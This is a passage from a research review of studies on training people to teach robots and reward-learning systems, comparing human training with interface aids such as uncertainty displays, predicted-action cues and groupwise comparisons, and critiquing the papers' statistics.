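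*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies reward model errors that do little harm when training favors answers that score above the language model's current average. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one, but the bad answer still scores below that average, training won't promote the bad answer. Errors about answers that the language model almost never gives also matter little. The same reward model can therefore be safe for training one language model and harmful for another that gives the overrated answers more often.

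## Whether people can be trained to teach better

Training people to teach might correct their consistent errors, which collecting more signals from them doesn't remove. In controlled trials, novices have learned to give robots much better demonstrations, and in one trial they still had an advantage two months later. But the trials are small, and most come from one laboratory at King's College London. Only one of that laboratory's trials covered judging a robot's actions, and none covered splitting a task into parts.

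### Machine teaching

To train teachers, researchers need a standard of good teaching. Machine teaching supplies one. Researchers start with a rule and an algorithm that learns rules from examples, then look for the examples that would lead the algorithm to that rule.

Suppose a robot has to learn the maximum width of object that fits in its hand. It sets the limit halfway between the widest object that has fitted and the narrowest that hasn't. If the true limit is 8 centimeters, a teacher who knows how the robot learns can show it objects of 6 and 10 centimeters, and the robot will set the limit at 8. A teacher who picks extreme cases, such as 1 and 20 centimeters, leaves it with a limit of 10.5. The smallest number of examples that can teach a rule to a given learner is called the teaching dimension, and here it is two.

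In general, the teacher chooses the set of examples D that minimizes

ρ(θ̃, θ\*), where θ̃ = A(D) and D contains at most n examples.

Here θ\* is the correct rule, θ̃ is the rule that algorithm A learns from the examples, and ρ is the distance between the two.

Anyone who can compute the ideal examples already knows the rule and could program it into the robot instead. The King's researchers therefore use machine teaching only for practice tasks with known answers. They hope that people will apply what they learn to tasks whose answers nobody can write down.

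Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, worked out the ideal examples for a motorized pendulum. The pendulum learns how much torque u to apply at a given angle q and speed v:

u = θ₁ sin q + θ₂v

Two numbers are unknown, so two examples are enough. Each example gives an angle, a speed and the right torque, and so supplies one equation. If the two examples are too alike, the equations nearly repeat each other, and a small error in a torque causes a large error in θ₁ and θ₂. To measure this, the researchers treat each example as an arrow with coordinates sin q and v, scaled to length 1. If ω is the angle between the two arrows, the teacher's score is

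s = 100 × |sin ω|.

Arrows at right angles score 100, while arrows 30 degrees apart score 50 and give four times the expected squared error in the learned numbers.

### From feedback to training

The King's work began with feedback given to people while they taught. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, asked 30 novices to guide a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested this at 140 points. They defined teaching efficiency as the share of points the robot mastered divided by the number of demonstrations. Someone whose robot masters 38% of the points after five demonstrations scores 7.6%, the median without feedback.

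When people saw a map of the robot's successful and failed routes after each demonstration, the median rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. The paper calls this an improvement of about 180%, but the new median is about 1.8 times the old one, which is an improvement of 76%. Everyone taught both with and without the map, and the paper doesn't mention varying the order, so practice may explain some of the gain.

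A second experiment comes closer to training, because its 36 participants, who worked at a plant nursery, taught the same task three times. Each time, they taught a larger robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. After every demonstration, one group of nine watched the robot try five test plants, in the corners and the center of the tray. The other groups watched the robot repeat the plant they had just demonstrated, chose their own tests, or saw nothing until the session ended.

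Across all the groups, people did not reliably improve from one session to the next. But by the third session, the group that saw the five tests averaged 27.0% efficiency, compared with 11.4% to 13.7% for the other groups. Repeating the task seems to have helped only people who could see where their robot still failed.

Efficiency is a risky measure, though, because people can raise it by giving fewer demonstrations. Each test took about 25 seconds, so five of them used up two minutes of a 15-minute session. The five-test group taught most efficiently but apparently had the least capable robots. Its robots ended up with 827 plants that they couldn't pick and that nobody had demonstrated, compared with 485 to 619 in the other groups. If these counts cover all three sessions, that is 31% of the plants for the five-test group and 18% to 23% for the rest.

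Aoyama and Howard tested whether any improvement would last after the feedback stopped. They randomly assigned 32 people to a guided or an unguided group. Everyone watched the pendulum perform the target motion, then used sliders to pick two combinations of angle and speed. The program supplied the torques, so people only had to choose good examples, not perform the task. In one round, the guided group saw the score for their choice and could revise it as often as they liked.

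While the score was visible, the guided group's choices improved by 39 points on average, and the unguided group's choices got worse by 4 (p = 0.009). The robot's error also fell more in the guided group, but not significantly (p = 0.062). Once the score disappeared, the guided group's choices were only 3 points better than at the start. On a second motion, where they had never seen a score, their choices were 35 points better than before, while the unguided group's hadn't changed (p = 0.029). It would be odd for people to carry a skill over to a new motion but lose it on the one they had practiced. One guided round was probably too little training, and the gain on the second motion could be partly luck.

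### Learning from the ideal answer

In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) gave people more practice. They ran two experiments with 32 novices each, one with a simulated two-jointed arm and one with a real desktop arm. Each novice had to teach the arm to move to a target point from anywhere in its workspace. The program showed the arm in a series of positions, and for each one the novice drew an arrow for the action the arm should take. During eight rounds of practice, the guided group saw the ideal arrow next to their own. The unguided group practiced without it, though both groups could watch the arm perform what it had learned.

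The researchers measured teaching error as the distance between the numbers in the arm's learned control rule and the correct ones. The table shows how much this error fell in the guided group:

| Skill and guidance | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained skill, ideal arrows visible | 69% | 88% |
| Trained skill, ideal arrows removed | 51% | about 76% |
| New skill, ideal arrows removed | 50% | 77% |

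The paper's main figures, gains of 79% on the trained skill and 64% on the new one, are averages of the two experiments. The 79% was measured in the last practice round, when the ideal arrows were still on the screen. Without the arrows, the average gain on the trained skill was also about 64%. The 76% in the table is an estimate from the average changes in error, since the paper gives no percentage. The unguided group improved little in simulation, and its error on the new skill increased with the real arm.

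For the new skill, the arm had to move to a line instead of a point, as it might when placing goods on a conveyor belt. The improvement on this skill is encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. Novices tended to start with long arrows aimed straight at the target. Most people in the unguided group then varied only the direction of their arrows, while the guided group learned to adjust both direction and length. With the real arm, the correct arrow covers a fifth of the remaining distance in both skills, so someone who had only learned to draw arrows of that length would do well on the new skill too. A new skill that required a different length would have better tested whether people had learned something general about teaching. The researchers also tested everyone right after training, so they did not measure longer retention.

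### Training people to give rewards

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, appear to have run the only controlled trial that trains people in evaluative feedback. Twenty novices, ten in each group, taught the desktop arm to reach a point by rating eight moves on a slider. The learner treated the ratings as rewards and worked out which policy would collect the most reward over time. The correct reward for a move was

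−0.01 × (distance² + length²)

where distance is how far the arm was from the target before the move, and length is how far it moved, both in millimeters.

The direction of the move doesn't affect its correct reward. If the arm is 30 millimeters from the target and moves 30 millimeters, the correct reward is −18, whether it lands on the target or ends up 60 millimeters away. Moving away lowers the arm's next reward instead. Few people would rate moves this way without training.

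During practice, the guided group saw the correct reward as a second bar on the slider. The exercises varied one thing at a time, such as the direction or length of the move, before mixing everything at random. The unguided group did the same exercises without the second bar.

After training, with the bar gone, the guided group's rating errors were 83% smaller than before, and the arm's average deviation from the ideal path was 89% smaller (p = 0.013). The unguided group did not change significantly. When people taught the arm to move to a line, which they had not practiced, the guided group's rating errors fell by 64%. The arm's deviation fell by 70%. The paper's abstract presents this drop as a result of the training, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same total reward in that task, which would make the arm's path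 a poor measure of how good the ratings were.

The evidence that ratings improved is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for the trained skill, using a Wilcoxon test, but with ten people's results before and after training, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.002. The analysis seems to have treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty.

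Training people to give rewards helped mainly in longer movements. The researchers trained another ten people to demonstrate actions instead. When the arm had to reach a point, it did better with the demonstrations in runs of up to 2.8 seconds and with the reward-trained group's ratings in longer runs.

People trained this way could teach a different learner badly. TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Under the formula above, staying put always gets the highest rating, so someone who had learned the formula perfectly would teach a TAMER robot to stand still.

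### Demonstrations that succeed but teach badly

Many robots now learn with neural networks, and nobody can specify in advance what weights a good network should have. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) therefore used a trial instead of calculating ideal examples. The researchers trained robots on each of four styles of demonstration, then used the style that produced the most successful robots as the goal for training people.

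The trial used simulated, scripted demonstrations of grasping an object and inserting a peg. Every demonstration completed its task. In the consistent style, the gripper followed similar paths at similar angles and speeds. Each of the other styles varied only one of these features. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of 30 demonstrations in each style, trained a policy on each set, and ran each policy ten times.

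| Style of demonstration | Success at grasping | Success at inserting |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path varies | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Gripper angle varies | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing varies | 2.5% | 0% |

Varying a single feature lowered the success rate by 70 percentage points on average. A likely reason is that 30 demonstrations are too few for the network to learn several ways of doing the same thing. If the gripper turns one way in some demonstrations and another way in others, the network has only a few examples of each. A person who watched all 30 succeed would have no reason to suspect a problem, and software that checked only for success would miss it too.

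The researchers then randomly assigned 20 novices to a trained or an untrained group of ten. Everyone wore an augmented-reality headset and moved real objects by hand, with their fingertips aligned to a virtual gripper. Both groups gave 90 practice demonstrations of lifting a prism. The trained group also saw a virtual tube showing the path to follow, saw the gripper turn red if its angle was wrong, and saw a bar showing whether they were moving too fast.

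The researchers removed the cues before every test. Each person gave 30 new demonstrations per test task, or 30 for each route in the obstacle task. The researchers trained a new policy on each person's demonstrations and ran it on a real robot arm, usually ten times. The table shows how often the robots succeeded:

| Test | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
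| Lift a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lift a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in the right order, after practice | 55% | 0% |
| Grasp an object behind an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Grasp five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

After practice, the trained group's robots were ahead of the untrained group's by 60 points on the prism and 66 on the cube, which gives the paper's average of 63. Every trained person improved more than every untrained person on both blocks, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups of ten. The demonstrations also changed as intended. With the prism, the average difference in gripper angle between two of a person's demonstrations fell from 19 degrees to 4 in the trained group and stayed at about 21 in the untrained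 group.

Practice alone didn't help the untrained group, but augmented reality may not have been necessary. The cues mostly taught people to do the task the same way every time, with the gripper pointing down and without rushing. A sheet of written advice might have achieved much of this, but no group received one. Another ten novices saw general warnings, for example about collisions, both in practice and while recording their test demonstrations. Their robots succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects. Those warnings differed from the training cues in content as well as timing, so this comparison can't show whether training works better than live help in general.

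About two months later, the same 20 people returned and taught new tasks without refresher training. For the obstacle task, they demonstrated 30 passes on the left and 30 on the right. The trained group's robots used both routes, so the trained people had learned more than one fixed movement. The trained person's robot did better in about 90 of the 100 possible pairings of a trained person with an untrained one.

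This is good evidence that an advantage lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the skill people lost. The untrained group did far better with fruit than it had with the blocks, so the tasks differed in difficulty. Repeating the prism test would have measured forgetting directly.

### Whether the skill fits another learner

None of the King's trials tested whether trained people could teach a different kind of learner, and the standard for good teaching varied between trials. Aoyama and Howard gave the highest scores to examples that differed as much as possible, while the 2026 trial taught people to repeat one style. Each standard suited its learner, because the pendulum needed two examples that supplied different information and the neural network needed many examples of one way of moving. Some variety was useful even for the neural network, since the scripted demonstrations started from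 different positions.

A trainer therefore has to know which features to vary and which to keep the same, and the right choice may depend on the learner. Someone's old teaching habits might stop working after they switch to a new robot or their robot gets a software update. A good test would be to train people to teach one learner and then have them teach another.

The evidence also depends heavily on one team, since Matthew Howard is an author of all five papers. Some support comes from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues cite work by Sakr and colleagues, who used augmented reality to reduce the number of demonstrations people needed without making their teaching less effective. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that people could teach better when a robot indicated which action it would choose next, though the robot gave this help during teaching.

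The closest evidence on splitting up tasks comes from the Brown study, in which people who chose skills from a menu wasted fewer choices as they practiced. They may have learned to plan better, or just become familiar with the menu. The study didn't test whether they could then write a better plan of their own.

### Changing how people compare behavior

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly set out to make people's choices fit whichever model the learner assumed. A learner may assume that people compare clips by partial return (the reward earned within the clip) or by regret (how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones). The researchers first taught everyone the delivery game's true rewards so that they could check each choice against both models.

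They tried three methods:

- **Showing the hidden quantity.** One group saw each clip's score, and another saw its "opportunity cost", which is its regret. Nobody told them to use these figures.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate the quantity, studied a worked example, and practiced on 12 pairs of clips with feedback. They then compared 50 new pairs without help.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

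The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the target model:

| Method | Target model | People (method / control) | Control group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
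| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity worked well for both models, but it requires knowing the true rewards, and a developer who knew those wouldn't need to ask for preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this method as a proof of concept.

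Training is more practical. The effect for partial return is convincing because it was large in both the original game and the new one. The 6.6-point gain for regret is less certain because the statistical tests treated nearly 500 choices per group as separate observations, although only ten people made them. One or two unusual people could therefore account for much of the difference. The trained groups also answered a reworded question, such as which path had the highest "score so far", and the rewording may have contributed to the effect.

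Removing inattentive or confused participants could also have hidden some of the benefit of regret training. In the training experiment, the researchers discarded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. They therefore compared nearly everyone who had learned about regret with the half of the control group that understood the game best.

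Closer agreement with the model usually helped the learner too. Using data from people trained on regret, the learner more often found rewards that led to near-optimal driving. It did poorly with data from people trained on partial return, even though their agreement with the model had risen by 22 points. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one vehicle reached the goal early. Without such pairs, the learner can't tell whether every move should earn slightly more or slightly less reward, which affects whether reaching the goal is worthwhile. After the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, the learner found good rewards more often with every group's data.

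People learned about a preference model in the delivery game and then, in the new game, compared clips of a spaceship that earned different rewards. Only the training on partial return carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue kept the regret training from carrying over. On a seven-point scale from "very easy" to "very difficult", people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return (p < 0.05).

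However, 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. The difficulty of the calculation may be a better explanation, since people trained on regret also rated their ability to do it lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Partial return only requires adding up what happens in the clip. To judge regret, people must work out the best route from where the clip ends, in a game they have only just learned. They also had less room to improve, because the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time. The regret-trained group's choices were no closer to the model than the control group's, but the learner still found good rewards more often with them.

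Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are harder to predict. It raised agreement with partial return by about ten points (p = 0.016) but did not raise agreement with regret. The researchers also tried it in a version of the game where tunnels send the vehicle to a random exit. Good decisions can have bad outcomes in this version, so they tested separate questions about the decisions and about where the vehicle ended up. Neither question significantly increased agreement with its target model. On a measure that also takes into account the probability the model assigns to each choice, the question about where the vehicle ended up, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made people's choices fit the regret model better instead.

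Developers may do better to start with the model that people already follow. In the training experiment, the control group's choices agreed with the partial return model 53.7% of the time and with the regret model 68.8% of the time. Assuming regret instead of partial return therefore raises agreement by about 15 points without training anyone, and training people to follow regret adds at most a few more.

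People can also follow a rule they only partly accept. Those trained on partial return in the delivery game rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. This may not matter in a game, where everyone has learned the same point values and the rule only determines how to use them, but outside a game trainers have to rely on their own sense of what matters. The experiments don't show whether people could apply a learned rule without also changing which outcomes they say they want.

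## How the interface and the learner can reduce mistakes

Better software can prevent some mistakes without training anyone. At Brown, the workers who taught the basic tasks most successfully moved the robot to new positions more often (21 times on average, compared with 9 for the others). So for the mission study, the designers programmed the robot to move itself to a new position whenever a worker tried to end a round with more than two candidate tasks still tied.

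### Why a new position helps

Feedback can distinguish two candidate tasks only on moves where they call for different buttons. Suppose "reach the charger" and "reach the charger without touching the table" are tied on the example board, where the table is directly left of the charger. If the robot starts directly above or below the charger, both tasks call for driving straight to it, and even perfect feedback can't break the tie as long as the robot stays in that column. From the cell left of the table, the first task calls for driving into the table and the second for going around it, so a single press breaks the tie. The two tasks call for different moves in 11 of the 23 cells without a table or charger.

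The program can do this without being given the target, because it only has to detect the tie and move the robot to another cell. A later version picks the starting cell that best distinguishes the remaining candidates.

The gap between 21 and 9 moves doesn't show that moving the robot caused success. More careful workers may have moved it more often and made fewer mistakes, and workers who gave up early had less time to move it. The mission study doesn't isolate the effect of the moves either, because its tasks were harder and everyone used the new version. A fair test would give the automatic moves to a random half of the workers on the same tasks. The moves probably help to break ties between candidate tasks, but they can't help if the trainer's task isn't among the candidates.

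A robot that learns from demonstrations can ask for one wherever it is most uncertain, but the trainer then has to jump between unrelated situations, which takes effort and can cause errors. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025) orders the requests by difficulty instead. The trainer first demonstrates the whole task once. The robot then practices from positions near the end of that demonstration and works back toward the start as it improves. At intervals, it asks for another demonstration from slightly farther away.

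In a study with 26 people, this method took less of their time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another method in which the robot chose what to ask for. People also taught better after the requests had stopped, including in situations they hadn't seen before. Because the robot made requests in both groups, the study doesn't show whether either method is better than letting people choose their own demonstrations.

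### Displays that change what trainers aim for

An agent can also show its trainer how uncertain it is or how well it is doing. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested both displays with 51 people who trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. Some had a background in artificial intelligence, and at least eight of those recruited couldn't program. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked for a week.

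One group saw a graph of the lines cleared in each game. Another saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, calculated as

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current situation to the three most similar ones in which the trainer had already given feedback. A control group saw neither graph.

| | No display | Uncertainty display | Performance display |
|---|---|---|---|
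| People | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Training time, compared with no display | – | +128% | +220% |
| Pieces placed during training | – | +274% | +565% |
| Feedback given | – | +390% | +165% |
| Lines the trained agent cleared per game | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

The uncertainty and performance displays both kept people training longer and led them to give more feedback, but neither significantly changed how well the agents played (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). The paper's abstract still presents the performance display as an improvement. The tests were also one-sided, and a two-sided test would double the p-value for the extra feedback in the performance group from 0.034 to about 0.07.

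Li and colleagues explain the results with the saying "you get what you measure", because people who could see the uncertainty bar tried to shrink it. Under the formula, any press in a new situation lowers the uncertainty, even if the press is wrong. The uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including stacks that were high in the middle, which probably taught the agent little. Within that group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better agents. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the difference it explains could be due to chance.

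### Showing what the robot expects

A learner can also show which action it predicts is right, so that the trainer can see what it has learned incorrectly. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a sorting task. Objects lay in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Whenever the trainer picked an object, the learner indicated which bin it predicted.

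The learner chooses that bin by giving each possible sorting rule a probability, which it updates after every example. Suppose rules that favor the nearest bin have a total probability of 80%, and rules that favor the matching shape have 20%. The learner will indicate the nearest bin even for an outer-ring object, so the teacher can see that it needs more examples of matching by shape.

The researchers had 87 online workers teach virtual learners, first without these predictions and then with them. The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

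- When the learner started with a strong bias toward the nearest bin, people showed it more outer-ring objects, and it learned to sort better.
- When it started with no bias, its sorting didn't improve, but people judged more accurately what it had learned.
- When it couldn't represent shape at all, people gave it more examples and its sorting got worse. They did become better at recognizing that it hadn't learned the outer-ring rule.

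In a second experiment, 17 students taught a real robot that turned its head toward the bin it expected. Nobody told the students what the head turns meant, and only nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had been or nodding in understanding. Only the nine taught better with the head turns. All 17 had first taught without them, so practice could have helped, but the other eight had the same practice and didn't improve. The nine may also have been more attentive. Explaining the head turns in a sentence might have helped the other eight. The arithmetic tutor AI2T is less likely to cause this confusion, because people mark the steps it proposes as right or wrong.

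### Asking about one part of the task

A robot can also name the part of the task it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) taught a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a table. The arm had to hold the cup upright, keep it close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If someone always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot therefore tells them, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

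The learner assumes that the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) measures feature i, θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is 0, the demonstration contains no evidence about θᵢ. After asking about the laptop, the learner gives the laptop a low β in the old demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations. It does the opposite for the other features.

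Twelve people with moderate experience operating robots tried three versions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behavior first, or named the feature. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test runs. It got worse by 0.018 with no explanation and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behavior first.

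Most of the benefit came from how the learner used the new demonstrations. When it weighted all features equally, the result after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other versions. When it used the special weights in all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question helped mainly because it justified an assumption about what people were paying attention to. A better assumption about the person also helps learners that infer a trainer's strategy for praise and silence.

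People usually concentrated on the feature the robot named, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misidentified its problem. But naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, and five people preferred it while five preferred watching the robot first. The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature. If it named the wrong one, the learner would discount useful evidence about that feature and keep relying on poor evidence about the one the robot should have named.

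### Making comparisons easier or more productive

When people teach by comparing behaviors, an interface can get several labels from one decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges video clips of a robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviors close together. Users choose two groups of clips and pick the better one. The program turns this choice into as many labeled pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so comparing two groups of eight gives eight labels.

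Ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. With groups, they produced 86.7% more labels, and 10.8% of the labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. They still produced more wrong labels in total with groups, about 20 for every 13 with pairs. The robots scored 1,043 points on average after group comparisons and 648 after pairs, but with ten people this difference wasn't statistically significant. The 69% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from simulated users, who chose groups according to the robot's true scores.

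The study gives little evidence about whether novices would benefit. The experts found the group interface harder to use, even after half an hour of training. It also works best if the user chooses a varied set of comparisons, which is easier for someone who knows how the learner uses them. A careless decision about two large groups produces several wrong labels at once. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend that users be well trained. The results for pairs may be more relevant to novices. Experts with a clear rule got about one label in eight wrong, and novices probably wouldn't do better on the same clips.

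More direct evidence supports a simpler aid. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface for comparing two chatbot answers. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, and the interface links similar claims and fades the less relevant ones. 160 online participants each made five comparisons with the aid and five without it. Their choices matched existing human labels 66.3% of the time with the aid and 61.6% without it (p = 0.029). The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out the most confident responses. Each choice took 18 seconds longer on average with the aid.

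Hiring more raters could also produce this improvement. If each person independently had a 61.6% chance of choosing correctly, the majority of three people would be right 67.1% of the time. The aid achieved nearly as much with 18 extra seconds. In practice, three people would do worse than 67.1%, because people tend to make mistakes on the same items. However, the study used only ten pairs of answers, and some "mistakes" may have been reasonable disagreements with the original raters. Some participants also found the extra information distracting on simple questions.

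### Letting people speak

The small trial at Brown tested whether a trainer could give feedback by voice instead of with buttons. The participant first gave the robot one example of her praise ("Good job!") and one of her criticism ("No!"). She then gave it a command, such as to go to the window and then to the fridge. Speech recognition turned the command into text, which a neural network translated into several candidate formulas. The robot's moves were decided by a weighted vote among these formulas, and her praise and criticism changed the weights.

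She also said things like "Keep going!", "Go back!" and "Turn left, two more steps!" The program tried to translate these remarks into formulas too, and a translation that matched all or part of a candidate could strengthen that candidate. This works for a remark that names a goal, such as the fridge. But the program could make little use of "Turn left", because its meaning depends on where the robot is and which way it is facing. That is a missed opportunity, since the students who taught the simulated car got about 95% of their directions right.

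The robot learned all four missions, and training times tended to fall as it learned more. During the third mission, a patrol between the window and the fridge, the participant realized she had been asking for the wrong thing. She gave long, complicated instructions to correct the mistake, but the program couldn't translate them properly. This limited the harm from her confused feedback, but it probably also meant the program ignored her corrections. The trial didn't compare speech with buttons, so it doesn't show whether speech reduces mistakes.

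### Better software or better-trained people

Training takes time from each new trainer, while an interface takes time to build and may slow down every use. The 90 practice demonstrations in the 2026 trial by Sun and colleagues might be worthwhile for someone who records demonstrations for a living, but hardly for someone who wants to teach a home robot two or three tasks. Interface delays add up for frequent users, since an extra 18 seconds per comparison comes to an hour after 200 comparisons.

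Training can also prepare people for only one kind of learner, as with the rating formula that Sun and colleagues taught in 2025. But an interface can adapt automatically when the learner changes. For example, a robot that shows which action it expects will show a different one after its software changes.

But help that depends on the learner's own model is limited by what that model leaves out. A robot that can't represent shape can't ask about shape, and the Brown program can't search for a position that would reveal a task missing from its list. If a trainer's consistent errors have made the wrong task look much more likely than the others, the program won't ask for help. A person who understands how the learner works is more likely to notice the problem.

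Training has better evidence of lasting effects than interface help does, since people in the 2026 trial still had an advantage two months later. Among the interface studies, Hou and Eiben found that people taught better after the robot stopped guiding them, but only in comparison with a different form of guidance. The studies of gaze, named features and chatbot claims didn't test how people did later without the help. This matters mainly if people switch to a robot that doesn't offer it. A robot that always picks its own starting positions may give its owner less practice in picking useful ones.
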